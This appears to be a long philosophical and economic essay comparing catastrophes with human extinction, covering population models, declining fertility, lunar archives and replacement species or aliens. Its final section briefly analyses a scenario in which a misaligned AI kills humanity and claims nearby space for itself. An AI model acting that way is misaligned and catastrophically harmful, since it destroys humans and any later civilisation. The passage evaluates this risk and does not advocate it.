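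| | Before | After the pandemic | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Capital | $320 trillion | $320 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Capital per person | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Wages (before = 100) | 100 | 126 | 100 |

After the war, survivors have the same wages and wealth on average as people had before. In these economic models, the number of children parents have depends on their own wages and wealth, not on how many other people there are. The survivors therefore each have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. The ratio is 1, whatever the relative strength of the income and substitution effects.

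Oddly, this reasoning implies that of the two hypothetical catastrophes that kill nine people in ten, the disease could leave a smaller long-run population than the war. If the war also destroyed nine tenths of the capital, wages would stay the same and the population would remain at a tenth of its old size. After the disease, each survivor would have ten times as much capital and wages would more than double. If the Barro-Becker calculation is right, the survivors would then have fewer children. The difference would be limited, because the disease could at most destroy the tenth of the future that the war would leave, and intact factories and libraries would still make it easier to rebuild industry. Alexandrie and Eden leave open whether a pandemic would have a disproportionately large or small effect on the long-run population.

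In a later summary of the chapter, Alexandrie notes that the result for the war holds in all three models only if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people and capital. Bombs that level half the world's factories would probably leave much more than half of its farmland usable. If natural resources limit the population's size, survivors would then have spare land and the population would grow back.

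| Model | Half the people die | Half the people and capital lost | Half the people, capital and natural resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | close to 0 | close to 0 | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | above 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Long-term value ratio in each case, assuming a long future.*

### How far to trust the ratio

The derivation assumes a separate budget for each catastrophe. But the forum post points out that spending on pandemic preparedness makes mild epidemics, catastrophic pandemics and extinction-level ones all less likely. Because nobody can buy protection against only the pandemics that kill 35% of people, the relevant quantity in practice is an average of the ratio over all the severities a programme affects.

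Preventing extinction is not necessarily the best use of money, even if this average is below 1 because most epidemics kill far less than 13% of humanity. According to the post, money meant for preventing extinction also prevents smaller disasters, so its ratio is an average too. When the same money helps prevent both extinction and smaller disasters, the programmes look more alike. This weakens both the case that preventing extinction is uniquely valuable and the case that something else is better.

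The derivation also depends on policymakers having divided their budgets well. If governments have neglected a particular risk, the next dollar spent on it could do much more good than its ratio suggests.

The most serious doubt is whether a fertility model could hold for long enough. Alexandrie and Eden's own illustration shows how much depends on this. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and providing that person's share of capital costs another $40,000, so $100 buys 0.0022 of a life. If the larger population persists in proportion and humanity can expect 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each person saved today adds 125 trillion later lives, and the $100 adds 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity is about a thousandth of that. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take their estimate literally, partly because cloning or other new technologies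 could change how people reproduce.

If a catastrophe halved the population, a later change in norms would not necessarily return it to its old path. If people everywhere began to want three children instead of two, the halved population would grow faster, but so would the population that would have existed without the catastrophe. A limit on resources would close the gap, because both populations would eventually reach it and become the same size. A single period at that limit, even thousands of years from now, would erase the catastrophe's effect on the size of all later generations.

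Alexandrie and Eden mention two ways resource limits could again constrain growth. Evolution might favour people who want large families, or AI might cause machine labour and capital to grow until energy or land ran short. A severe collapse could be a third way. Resource limits governed population for most of human history, and the ancient societies whose numbers recovered within a few centuries were farming or foraging under those limits. If survivors lost industry and went back to farming by hand, their numbers might recover more reliably than those of a rich society that had lost a third of its people.

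In a footnote, Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that futures with a resource ceiling might contain most expected future lives, even if they are unlikely. Suppose such futures have a 10% chance but would hold 100 times as many people as futures without a ceiling. They would then account for about 92% of expected future lives. A catastrophe with a ratio of 1 in futures without a ceiling and almost 0 in futures with one would have an overall ratio of about 0.08.

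### A population already on its way down

The comparison so far has assumed that the population would have held steady or grown without a catastrophe. Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that it is likely to shrink anyway. About two thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace their generation, which takes slightly more than two each.

If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, there would be fewer than 30 billion more births, ever. There have been about 120 billion so far, so four fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. Geruso and Spears kept this estimate in the published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*. Changing the rate affects the timing more than the outcome:

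| Children per woman | Place with a similar rate | Share of all human lives still to come | Year when births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |

More recent work suggests the decline could start sooner than many demographers expected. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In *Terra Incognita*, published in August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

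#### Would birth rates rise again?

Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries with good records where women's average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9. The average has not risen above 2 again in any of them. They know of no force that would hold the world's average at 2, since couples choose only the size of their own families.

A common objection is that religious groups with large families will eventually make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that this would require birth rates in those groups to stay high and most of their children to remain members. Neither seems likely, because a high birth rate once meant six children and now means about 2.5, and many children do not adopt their parents' way of life.

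Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that later generations will want something different. His criticism is strongest for the distant dates in the table. The population would stay on the projected path until 2445 only if about 17 generations kept making similar choices. The 27 countries are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all had low birth rates in the same few decades and under many of the same influences. Geruso and Spears do not claim certainty, and they cite a forecast that gives the world a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300.

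#### What a shrinking population does to the ranking

If the projection is right, V is about 30 billion lives, and the total loss from extinction today, including future lives, would be less than five times the number of people killed. Resources would be unlikely to limit a shrinking population, so people lost in a catastrophe would probably never be replaced. A war that killed 99% of humanity would then leave only about 300 million future births, and Parfit's second step would be tiny, as it is in the social norms model.

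Low birth rates alone might not lead to extinction. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) notes that two earlier studies of low fertility reported no results that ended in extinction. Geruso and Spears are more worried that a small population would be vulnerable. Fewer people would produce fewer new ideas and could specialise less, so a world of a few million might be unable to develop a new vaccine. Some dangers also cost the same to prevent whatever the size of the population, as deflecting an asteroid might. A 0.1% tax on 10 billion people would raise more for this than a 50% tax on 10 million equally rich people.

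A catastrophe would bring that vulnerable period closer. At 1.66 children per woman, births fall below 20 million a year in 2345 and below 10 million a century later. If a war killed half of all people and the survivors' birth rate stayed the same, births would fall below 10 million a century earlier, in 2345.

These economies of scale also cast doubt on the nuclear war example. Alexandrie and Eden assume that half as many people with half as much capital would be as productive per person as before. If a smaller population were poorer per person, wages would fall after the war, and survivors might choose to have more or fewer children than the simple model implies.

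### How large a future there was to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks estimates of V are usually far too high, and not only because of birth rates. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he considers William MacAskill's illustration of 10 billion people per century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Humanity would reach that total only if it survived all 5 million centuries.

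If there is instead a constant chance, x, of extinction in each century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − x) ÷ x more centuries. If x is 20%, that is four centuries and 40 billion lives. If x is 1%, it is 99 centuries and about a trillion lives. Many people worried about extinction put the risk for the present century near 20%. Ord, for example, estimates about one in six. Thorstad concludes that the more dangerous the future is, the less there is to gain from preventing any one catastrophe, because another would probably follow.

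Economists use similar reasoning when they discount future benefits because there may be nobody around to enjoy them. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, with 10 billion people per century, the expected number of future lives is about 95 billion.

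With V at 40 billion, extinction would remove about five times as many future lives as present ones, so the death toll would matter again when comparing catastrophes. The time survivors take to recover would matter too. If they needed 500 years and faced a 20% risk of extinction each century, they would have a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of recovering. At 1% per century, the chance would be 95%. But survivors might face far less risk than that until they regained advanced technology.

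Thorstad's critics reply that he gets such low numbers by assuming the risk never falls. Even a 1% chance that humanity survives this century and then reduces the risk to almost nothing would by itself add 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> expected lives, more than 10,000 times Thorstad's 40 billion. He accepts that a permanent drop in risk would make V very large again, but he considers the prediction of such a drop a striking claim that needs much better support. Roberts's charge of fanaticism could also be made here, because the calculation multiplies a small chance by an enormous future.

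This reply depends on an assumption about population as well as about risk. Even a perfectly safe humanity would not produce 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives if it kept shrinking. Its population would have to stay large for millions of years, most obviously through a return to larger families, with growth stopping only when resources ran short. In that kind of future, the population would also recover after any catastrophe that left survivors and resources. The assumptions that make V enormous therefore also tend to support Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Someone who expects a small and shrinking population has much less reason to treat the last 1% of deaths as especially bad.

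## What objects and records left behind are worth

A catastrophe that kills everyone can still leave behind much of what people made. Suppose a disease kills everyone but leaves every museum, library and city standing, while a war kills everyone and burns them all. Suppose too that both do the same harm to animals and plants, so that they differ only in the objects they leave. It is hard to say for whom the disease would be less bad, even if it seems less bad overall.

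With no survivors, r is 0 and the loss formula becomes D + H + V × (1 − s). Both events kill the same people and end the same human future, so they can differ only in H, the worth of the objects and records destroyed, and in s, which is higher if a later civilisation could use what humans left. Someone who thinks a library matters only because a later species might read it should set H to zero and count the library in s.

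Any difference in H would also be temporary. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, expect erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust to remove the traces of civilisation fairly quickly, and the contents of libraries to disappear sooner. An empty museum protects its paintings only until the roof fails, so after the disease they would still be lost, but later.

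### Beauty that nobody sees

One reason to call the disease less bad is that beautiful things might be good even if nobody sees them. Henry Sidgwick rejected this idea in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He allowed that people can pursue beauty or knowledge without thinking about who will benefit, but he thought that, on reflection, such goods are worth seeking only if they contribute to human happiness or excellence. He also held that knowledge exists only in minds, which implies that a library with no possible readers contains no knowledge.

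In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore quoted Sidgwick's passage and replied by comparing two imaginary worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever could see. One is as beautiful as anyone can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people would have a duty to create it if they could do nothing better. He accepted that nobody would ever face such a choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it. But if the beautiful world adds any value just by existing without them, then something outside human life has value and Sidgwick is wrong.

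Anyone who applies this test has to picture the two worlds, so their preference may come from imagining what it would be like to be there, which Moore asked his readers to exclude.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this was one of the book's most contested claims, though some environmental ethicists now hold a similar view. Moore himself weakened it in *Chapter VI* of the same book, where he agreed with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" beside the consciousness of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

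Moore also thought that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this applies to beauty. Admiring something beautiful has a moderate value, a. The existence of the beautiful thing has a value, b, which is tiny or zero. When someone admires a beautiful thing that really exists, the combination adds a significant further value, c. A museum full of visitors is therefore worth a + b + c. Both catastrophes remove a and c, and the war also removes b. By Moore's estimates, the surviving paintings offset almost none of the loss unless somebody eventually comes to look at them.

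His comparison doesn't clearly favour catastrophes that leave cities standing. They spare landfills and car parks as well as museums, and someone who values unseen beauty might prefer the forest that would grow over a ruined city.

### Things people cared about

A painting differs from a sunset in that people made it and looked after it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose view Mogensen discusses, thought valuable things deserve protection for their own sake, even when people could replace them with something better. He called this attitude conservative, with a small "c". A person can value a thing this way because of a personal connection with it or because of what it is. Only the second could give anyone a reason to care about a museum that will outlast everyone connected to it.

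Mogensen points out that Cohen's view is about how people should respond to valuable things and does not by itself rank outcomes. But a conservative could rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last. The surviving paintings would then offset a small part of the loss for as long as they lasted.

A conservative might also value species and ecosystems. Mogensen cites evidence that over the past 500 years mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as in the five largest mass extinctions. To someone who wants to conserve existing species, humanity looks like one of the main threats to what is worth conserving.

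Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. As Mogensen explains, the value rests on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Frick's view would explain why people want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. On this view, a library that outlasts its readers preserves nothing of what made humanity valuable, because it has none of those capacities. It may still have value of its own, as a great work of art does. Someone who cared only about accumulated culture might say that part of humanity survives in the library. *‘Humanity’* describes this kind of dependence, in which what people value about humans determines what they count as humanity's survival.

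*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) describes Samuel Scheffler's account, which starts from people's attachment to a way of life with a particular history and culture. On this account, part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Extinction would end that way of life even if every building survived, because no one would be left to worship in the temples or carry on the rest of the culture.

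Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Such attachments suggest that surviving objects could benefit people who saw extinction coming, since they might find some comfort in knowing their books and monuments would outlast them. This comfort would reduce D even if nobody ever read the books afterwards.

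The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for people who are already dead, because nobody would be left to remember them. Surviving gravestones would not prevent this, because a name on a stone is not a memory. They would only make it reversible, if someone who could read the names found them before the stones wore away.

#### Unfinished projects

Knutzen thinks accounts like Scheffler's put too much weight on preserving things. In his view, extinction is bad partly because it would cut short humanity's unfinished projects. His main example is science, which gets closer over time to its goal of systematically understanding nature. He thinks art can be worth continuing even though it has no such goal to complete.

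He compares a long project to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the win even though they never see the finish. He also argues that this kind of progress has a value separate from welfare. He thinks that if physicists found a single theory of all physical forces, human history would be more meaningful even if nobody was any happier for it. He has some sympathy for the worry that a cultural achievement would be pointless if it did no one any good, but he thinks this worry assumes that only welfare matters.

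In terms of his comparison, a library that survives extinction is a baton lying on the track. It doesn't bring the finish closer, but another runner could pick it up and start where humans stopped. Knutzen writes that people can find such achievements important even if they don't contribute to them, which suggests that a later species would make up for some of the loss by finishing the work. If the library burned, that species would have to start from the beginning.

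Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, accepts for the sake of argument that human history can be meaningful in the way a life can, but draws different conclusions. Besides science, people find meaning in making art and helping others, which never reach an end. Humanity would also have a reason to continue even if it had not yet started anything worthwhile, just as a person with an empty life has a reason to find something to do. It should not matter in itself whether billions of people complete science in 50 years or the same number do so over 5,000. Masny concludes that this loss resembles the loss of future welfare, since both consist of good things that extinction would prevent. If so, most of it belongs in V, and objects people have already made cannot replace it.

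### How much these values could add

James Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* that values of this kind add little to the case against extinction. He is replying to Frick and Scheffler, and to Kaczmarek and Beard's suggestion that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, surviving monuments could not replace descendants, because the sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have good lives.

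Fanciullo's argument uses a series of possible futures, all with the same very large number of people. At the top, every life is barely worth living. At the bottom, every life is barely not worth living. Each step down turns one slightly good life into a slightly bad one. He assumes that his opponents would prefer the top future to extinction, and extinction to the bottom one. In the middle, good and bad lives balance exactly. He then asks about the future one step below the middle, where total welfare is just negative:

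- If this future is not better than extinction, the extra value of humanity's existence is only enough to break a tie. It counts for no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.
- If it is better than extinction, there must be a point further down where the extra value no longer outweighs the bad lives. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose that point.
- His opponents might say that this future and extinction are too different to rank precisely, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. But they would still have to say where the futures become definitely worse than extinction, and he thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

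Someone who counts only welfare avoids the problem, because the line falls exactly in the middle.

The argument weakens a ranking of catastrophes less than it weakens a judgment about whether extinction is bad. Suppose humanity's existence has enormous value whenever total welfare is positive, and none otherwise. This value would almost never change whether extinction is bad, but it could make extinction much worse than a war with survivors. The charge of arbitrariness also applies to most choices between different kinds of good. A government choosing between repairing a cathedral and expanding a hospital cannot name an exact exchange rate, but it need not conclude that the cathedral is worthless.

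We can rank the two catastrophes at the start of this section without an exchange rate, because they kill the same people. If H is worth anything, the disease is less bad. But the difference may be very small. For someone who valued all the world's museums and libraries as highly as a million human lives, losing them would add only about 0.01% to the harm of 8.2 billion deaths.

### An archive for the next civilisation

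Objects could make a much larger difference if another civilisation found them. Turchin and Denkenberger propose storing human data and DNA on the Moon in case a catastrophe kills all humans but leaves other animals alive. They hope that if another species evolved intelligence on Earth, perhaps 100 million years from now, it would use the archive to bring humans back. Aliens visiting the solar system might do the same.

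*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a lunar archive for human survivors, but Turchin and Denkenberger think survivors could probably rebuild most of civilisation without one.

#### What it would hold

By one estimate, the archive would need at least about 100 gigabytes. A typical book takes up about a megabyte, the text of the English Wikipedia about 10 gigabytes, and one human genome about 700 megabytes. Since people's genomes are about 99.9% alike, the archive could store one in full and only the differences for thousands of others. DNA from hundreds of people would guard against inbreeding.

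A digital genome might not be enough to revive humans, because it leaves out other information that cells need. Turchin and Denkenberger would add dried blood or other tissue, and perhaps frozen embryos. They also want films of daily life and child-rearing, because they think reviving people without human culture would be wrong. Pictures and films would teach the finders a human language. A recorder on the Moon could store about 100 kilobytes of news a day, so the archive would include an account of how humanity died.

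#### How anyone would find it

The archive would have to be underground. By Turchin and Denkenberger's figures, a meteorite weighing about a kilogram hits a given ten-metre square once in 25 million years, so a lander left on the surface would be hit about four times in 100 million years. A small disk buried a metre or two down would probably be safe. Tissue would also have to stay below −196°C, which is possible only in polar craters that sunlight never reaches.

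A later civilisation would need a sign to know where to dig, so Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking the spot with an obviously artificial pattern of craters. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres across to be visible through a one-metre telescope on Earth, and making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tons. One-ton projectiles could make craters five to ten metres across, but the civilisation would probably find those only once it had spacecraft.

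This limits how useful any warning could be. People landed on the Moon 24 years after they first used nuclear weapons. A civilisation with a similar history would find the cheaper markers too late to use advice about inventing such weapons, but perhaps in time to use advice about engineered diseases.

#### What humans would get in return

Turchin and Denkenberger describe the plan as a form of "acausal" deal, in which two parties who can never negotiate each do their part because they expect the other to. Humans would supply scientific data, art and a warning, and the finders would revive humanity out of gratitude or fairness. But Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that the finders, who would already have the data, could keep it and do nothing. The finders might also have moral doubts, just as many people today think it would be wrong to recreate Neanderthals, who might suffer in a world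 they were not adapted to.

Even if the finders kept their side of the deal, revived humans would probably be few and have little power. They would depend on beings with much better technology, who might want them mainly for study. A small share of a very large future could still be a lot, though the finders could take back whatever they gave. If they settled the whole galaxy and gave humans one ten-thousandth of it, humans would have about 10 million stars.

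A warning to whoever finds our records could easily matter more than the chance that they revive us. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the finders revive humans and give them a ten-thousandth of their resources. The expected human share is then one part in 100,000. If the warning raised the finders' chance of long-term survival by one percentage point, the gain would be 1,000 times as large, provided that their future is as valuable as one run by humans. Someone who cared only about humans would count only the revival.

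Turchin and Denkenberger's proposed archive would lead to humans being revived only if a new civilisation appears, the archive lasts, and someone finds it and is willing and able to revive them. They think reviving humans would probably be worth much less than having a civilisation at all, because the finders could already settle the galaxy themselves. They estimate that adding a one-kilogram archive to an already planned Moon lander would cost about a million dollars, but they expect any single archive of this kind to be lost.

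### Archives that exist now

The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit, has tried to put a library on the Moon. Its founder told Scientific American that it aims to preserve civilisation for millions or billions of years. According to Astrobotic, a company that builds lunar landers, the first version held 30 million pages but did not land successfully in 2019. The foundation planned to send a second, with more than 60 million pages, on Astrobotic's Peregrine lander in 2024, but a propellant leak kept Peregrine from reaching the Moon. Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* reports that another lander, Odysseus, carried a data storage unit to the surface in February 2024, although the lander came to rest on its side. A lunar ark of frozen seeds and other samples inside a lava tube, described in Smithsonian Magazine, is still only a proposal.

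Most of the other archives that Turchin and Denkenberger surveyed in 2018 are for human readers in the nearer future:

| Archive | What it holds | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Film archive near the Svalbard seed vault | data on microfilm | 500 to 1,000 years |
| Rosetta disk | Genesis in about 1,000 translations | 10,000 years on Earth |
| Memory of Mankind | text on ceramic plates in a salt mine | 1 million years |
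| LAGEOS satellite | a plaque designed by Carl Sagan | 8.4 million years |
| EchoStar 16 satellite | 100 images on a silicon disk | billions of years |

Only the EchoStar disk is likely to last 100 million years, and its 100 images hold far too little information to revive anyone or explain how humanity died. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest storing a fuller record in the nuclear waste repository Finland has dug 420 metres down in granite, where adding a few disks would cost very little. The waste might help later archaeologists find the disks, since traces of a natural nuclear reactor in Gabon were still detectable after two billion years.

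## Whether another species or aliens could take humanity's place

After a catastrophe, another species on Earth might evolve enough intelligence to build a technological civilisation, or a civilisation from another planet might settle the part of space that humans would otherwise have settled. Either could make up for part of the future that humans lost, even if it dug up an archive on the Moon and never read it. In the loss formula, s is the contribution of these successors.

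### A pathogen compared with an asteroid

Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, compares two disasters that each kill 99% of people. One is an engineered pathogen that does not infect other species. The other is an asteroid 15 kilometres across, which also kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Harling supposes that humanity dies out in both cases and assigns some illustrative probabilities:

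| | Pathogen | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster in the next century | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that intelligent life never returns afterwards | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of losing humanity with no replacement | 0.7% | 0.0095% |

Someone who counts only human extinction would consider the pathogen 100 times as important as the asteroid. Counting the species that might come later reduces that ratio to about 74, if their future would be as good as a human one. If it would be half as good, the ratio is about 87. The asteroid would become the greater concern only if intelligent life were more than 99% certain to return after the pathogen.

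Carl Shulman made his point about how many people would survive a 99% loss in reply to this example, and Harling agreed that probably neither disaster would cause extinction. A pathogen that killed everyone might still spare chimpanzees, which Shulman thinks are well placed to evolve as our ancestors did. An asteroid would have to be far more destructive to kill everyone, since people have food stores and can produce some food without sunlight. An asteroid that destructive would leave few other animals alive, so the chance that intelligence never returns could be higher than 95%. Even if that chance were 100%, the pathogen would still outweigh the asteroid by a factor of 70.

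Harling also suggests that intelligence might take a million years to return after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid. Even the longer delay would only slightly reduce the volume of space a new civilisation could reach. The expansion of the universe gradually carries galaxies out of reach, but the researcher Lukas Finnveden calculates that a civilisation starting 10 billion years from now could still reach 15% of the volume that humans can. At that average rate of loss, waiting 100 million years would reduce the reachable volume by about 2%.

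### When a new species could make up for the loss

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, uses three probabilities to test the idea that other life would be better off without humans:

- P<sub>1</sub> is the chance that humans avoid extinction and settle a world outside the solar system before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.
- P<sub>2</sub> is the chance that new intelligent life evolves if humans die out.
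- P<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the new species then succeeds at the same task.

Human extinction would improve the prospects of life from Earth only if P<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>3</sub> > P<sub>1</sub>, where P<sub>1</sub> is humanity's chance of success, P<sub>2</sub> is the chance that a replacement species evolves, and P<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the replacement succeeds. If P<sub>1</sub> were 30% and P<sub>2</sub> were 40%, P<sub>3</sub> would have to be above 75%. Tonn finds this hard to believe, because a new species could just as easily be worse than humans as better. If the two species were equally likely to succeed, the inequality could never hold, since P<sub>2</sub> is less than 1.

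If success is worth the same whoever achieves it, the same probabilities give s = P<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>3</sub> ÷ P<sub>1</sub>, and Tonn's inequality holds exactly when s is greater than 1. When the two species are equally capable, s equals P<sub>2</sub>, which is 0.30 for Harling's pathogen and 0.05 for the asteroid.

How humans died out would also affect P<sub>3</sub>. If they destroyed themselves with their own technology, that would be some evidence that technological species tend to do so. An asteroid impact would not be evidence about whether the next species could control its weapons.

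Estimates of P<sub>2</sub> differ widely. Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, assumed that it was low. In the later paper he cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that if Earth's history ran again from slightly different conditions, intelligent life might well not appear. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) quotes a comment by William MacAskill that one could reasonably put the chance of another technological species at 90%.

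### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Another species would have limited time to take humanity's place. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, and Brownlee (2009) lists the loss of carbon dioxide, then of the oceans, and later the Sun's red giant phase among the long-term threats to advanced life. Harling estimates that Earth will remain habitable for another 600 million years, while Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* estimates about a billion. What can evolve in that time depends heavily on which animals survive the catastrophe.

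| Most advanced survivors | Time from a similar stage to humans | How often that fits into 0.5 to 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | about 6 million years | roughly 80 to 170 times |
| Small mammals | 66 million years | 8 to 15 times |
| Simple animals with nerves | about 550 million years | once or twice at most |
| Microbes | about 4 billion years | not at all |

Life has recovered from severe losses. About 96% of species died out roughly 250 million years ago, and the vertebrates that came later had larger brains. But the table gives only the time that one successful lineage took. Our ancestors took six million years to evolve from ape to human, which does not show how long it would usually take for some ape to begin evolving that way. A species that did evolve quickly would also be short of easily mined coal, since new deposits take far longer than a few million years to form.

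#### What our own history can show

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth in good time does not show that it would probably do so again, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back on a history in which every necessary step had succeeded.

Researchers often model the evolution of intelligent life as a series of "hard steps", as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains. Each step, such as the origin of life, has a small chance of happening that stays the same from one period to the next. A step is hard if the average wait for it is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If the average wait is 100 billion years, the chance of the step happening in any given billion years is about 1%.

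Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps. Almost every planet runs out of time before completing them, but on the few where all the steps happen, they are spread fairly evenly. The average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one both equal the habitable period divided by n + 1. This holds whether a typical step would take 100 billion years or 100 trillion, so we can infer very little about how hard a step was from the length of a gap in the fossil record.

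Earth's habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, and humans appeared with about 1 billion left. Under the model, that timing fits four or five hard steps. If evolution were instead slow but reliable, it would be a coincidence that it took almost as long as Earth stays habitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew on such evidence in their 2020 paper, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*.

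Even if they are right, a second technological species on Earth could still be likely, depending largely on which evolutionary steps were hardest. If the hardest were the origin of life and the first complex cells, animals that survived a catastrophe, as some would in most cases, would not have to repeat them. If the hardest was the step from clever animals to ones that build and improve technology, P<sub>2</sub> could be very low even with every other species alive. The rarity of intelligent life is therefore stronger evidence against aliens than against a replacement for humans on Earth.

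Other branches of life offer better evidence about the last step, because our existence does not depend on how they evolved. Crows, parrots and octopuses all became intelligent separately from primates, so intelligence of a general kind seems fairly easy to evolve. But Brownlee notes that only humans, among Earth's many intelligent species, have science and technology. Australia's animals evolved largely in isolation for tens of millions of years before people arrived, and none made tools on anything like a human scale. This makes MacAskill's 90% look high, though half a billion years on every continent would provide many more chances for a technological species to evolve.

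### How much space aliens would take

Finnveden has estimated how much of the space that humans could settle would go to aliens instead. Finnveden starts with great uncertainty about how often planets produce civilisations that spread between galaxies, then narrows the range using two considerations.

No alien civilisation has reached our galaxy, so such civilisations cannot be very common. But the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If two hypotheses seem equally likely at first, and civilisations are a million times more common on one than on the other, the rule favours the first by a million to one. Together, these considerations suggest that civilisations are about as common as they can be without one having already arrived.

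Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. On average, others had already claimed 95% of the space that probes from Earth could reach. Of the 5% that Earth would reach first, about 70% would eventually go to aliens if humans never came, and about 30% would stay empty. Finnveden's summary gives these rounded figures, and the main simulation gave 64% and 36%. Under other assumptions about planets and travel, the aliens' share ranged from roughly 50% to 80%.

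#### If aliens are rare after all

The self-indication assumption is controversial. Its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, treats our existence as much weaker evidence that life is common, because a large enough universe would contain someone like us however rare life is. Under the self-sampling assumption, Center on Long-Term Risk is about 85% confident that humans would never meet an expanding alien civilisation. But if planets around long-lived dim stars can certainly support advanced life, aliens become likely under this assumption too.

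In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg explains why the lack of any sign of aliens need not be surprising. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of best guesses, such as the share of planets where life begins. Some of those guesses could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and once the calculation includes that uncertainty, it is quite plausible that humans are alone in the galaxy. Toby Ord also thinks humans are more likely than not to be alone in the region they could affect.

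Someone who doubts that aliens exist may still have reason to act as if they do. On some decision theories, people should choose as if they were also choosing for every exact copy of themselves elsewhere in the universe. If civilisations are common, there are more copies, so the choice has more effect. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that people who care about total welfare and accept such a decision theory should act as if aliens are almost certain to exist, while those who care about average welfare generally should not.

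### An AI that keeps the space for itself

A plague that kills everyone leaves Earth and its surroundings open to a later species or to aliens. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that a misaligned AI probably would not leave them open, because it would have its own uses for the resources. Harling similarly assumes that an AI that wiped out humans would also wipe out any equally intelligent species that evolved later.

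A commenter on the alien colonization post used Finnveden's figures to work out how much this matters. The calculation leaves out the 95% of space that others reach first, since no catastrophe on Earth affects it. Plain extinction wastes only the 30% of the remaining space that would stay empty, provided aliens use their share as well as humans would. An AI that takes all of the remaining space and does nothing of value with it wastes 100%. Preventing the AI catastrophe is therefore worth about three times as much (1 ÷ 0.3) as preventing an equally likely plain extinction. If aliens would take 64% of the remaining space, as in the main simulation, instead of 70%, the ratio is 2.8.

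More generally, let a be the value of what aliens do with a region, as a fraction of what humans would do with it, and let m be the same fraction for the AI. Then:

**relative importance of stopping the AI = (1 − m) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × a)**

| | AI's use is harmful (m = −0.5) | AI's use is worthless (m = 0) | AI's use is half as good as humans' (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens as good as humans (a = 1) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
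| Aliens half as good (a = 0.5) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Aliens worthless (a = 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Aliens harmful (a = −0.5) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
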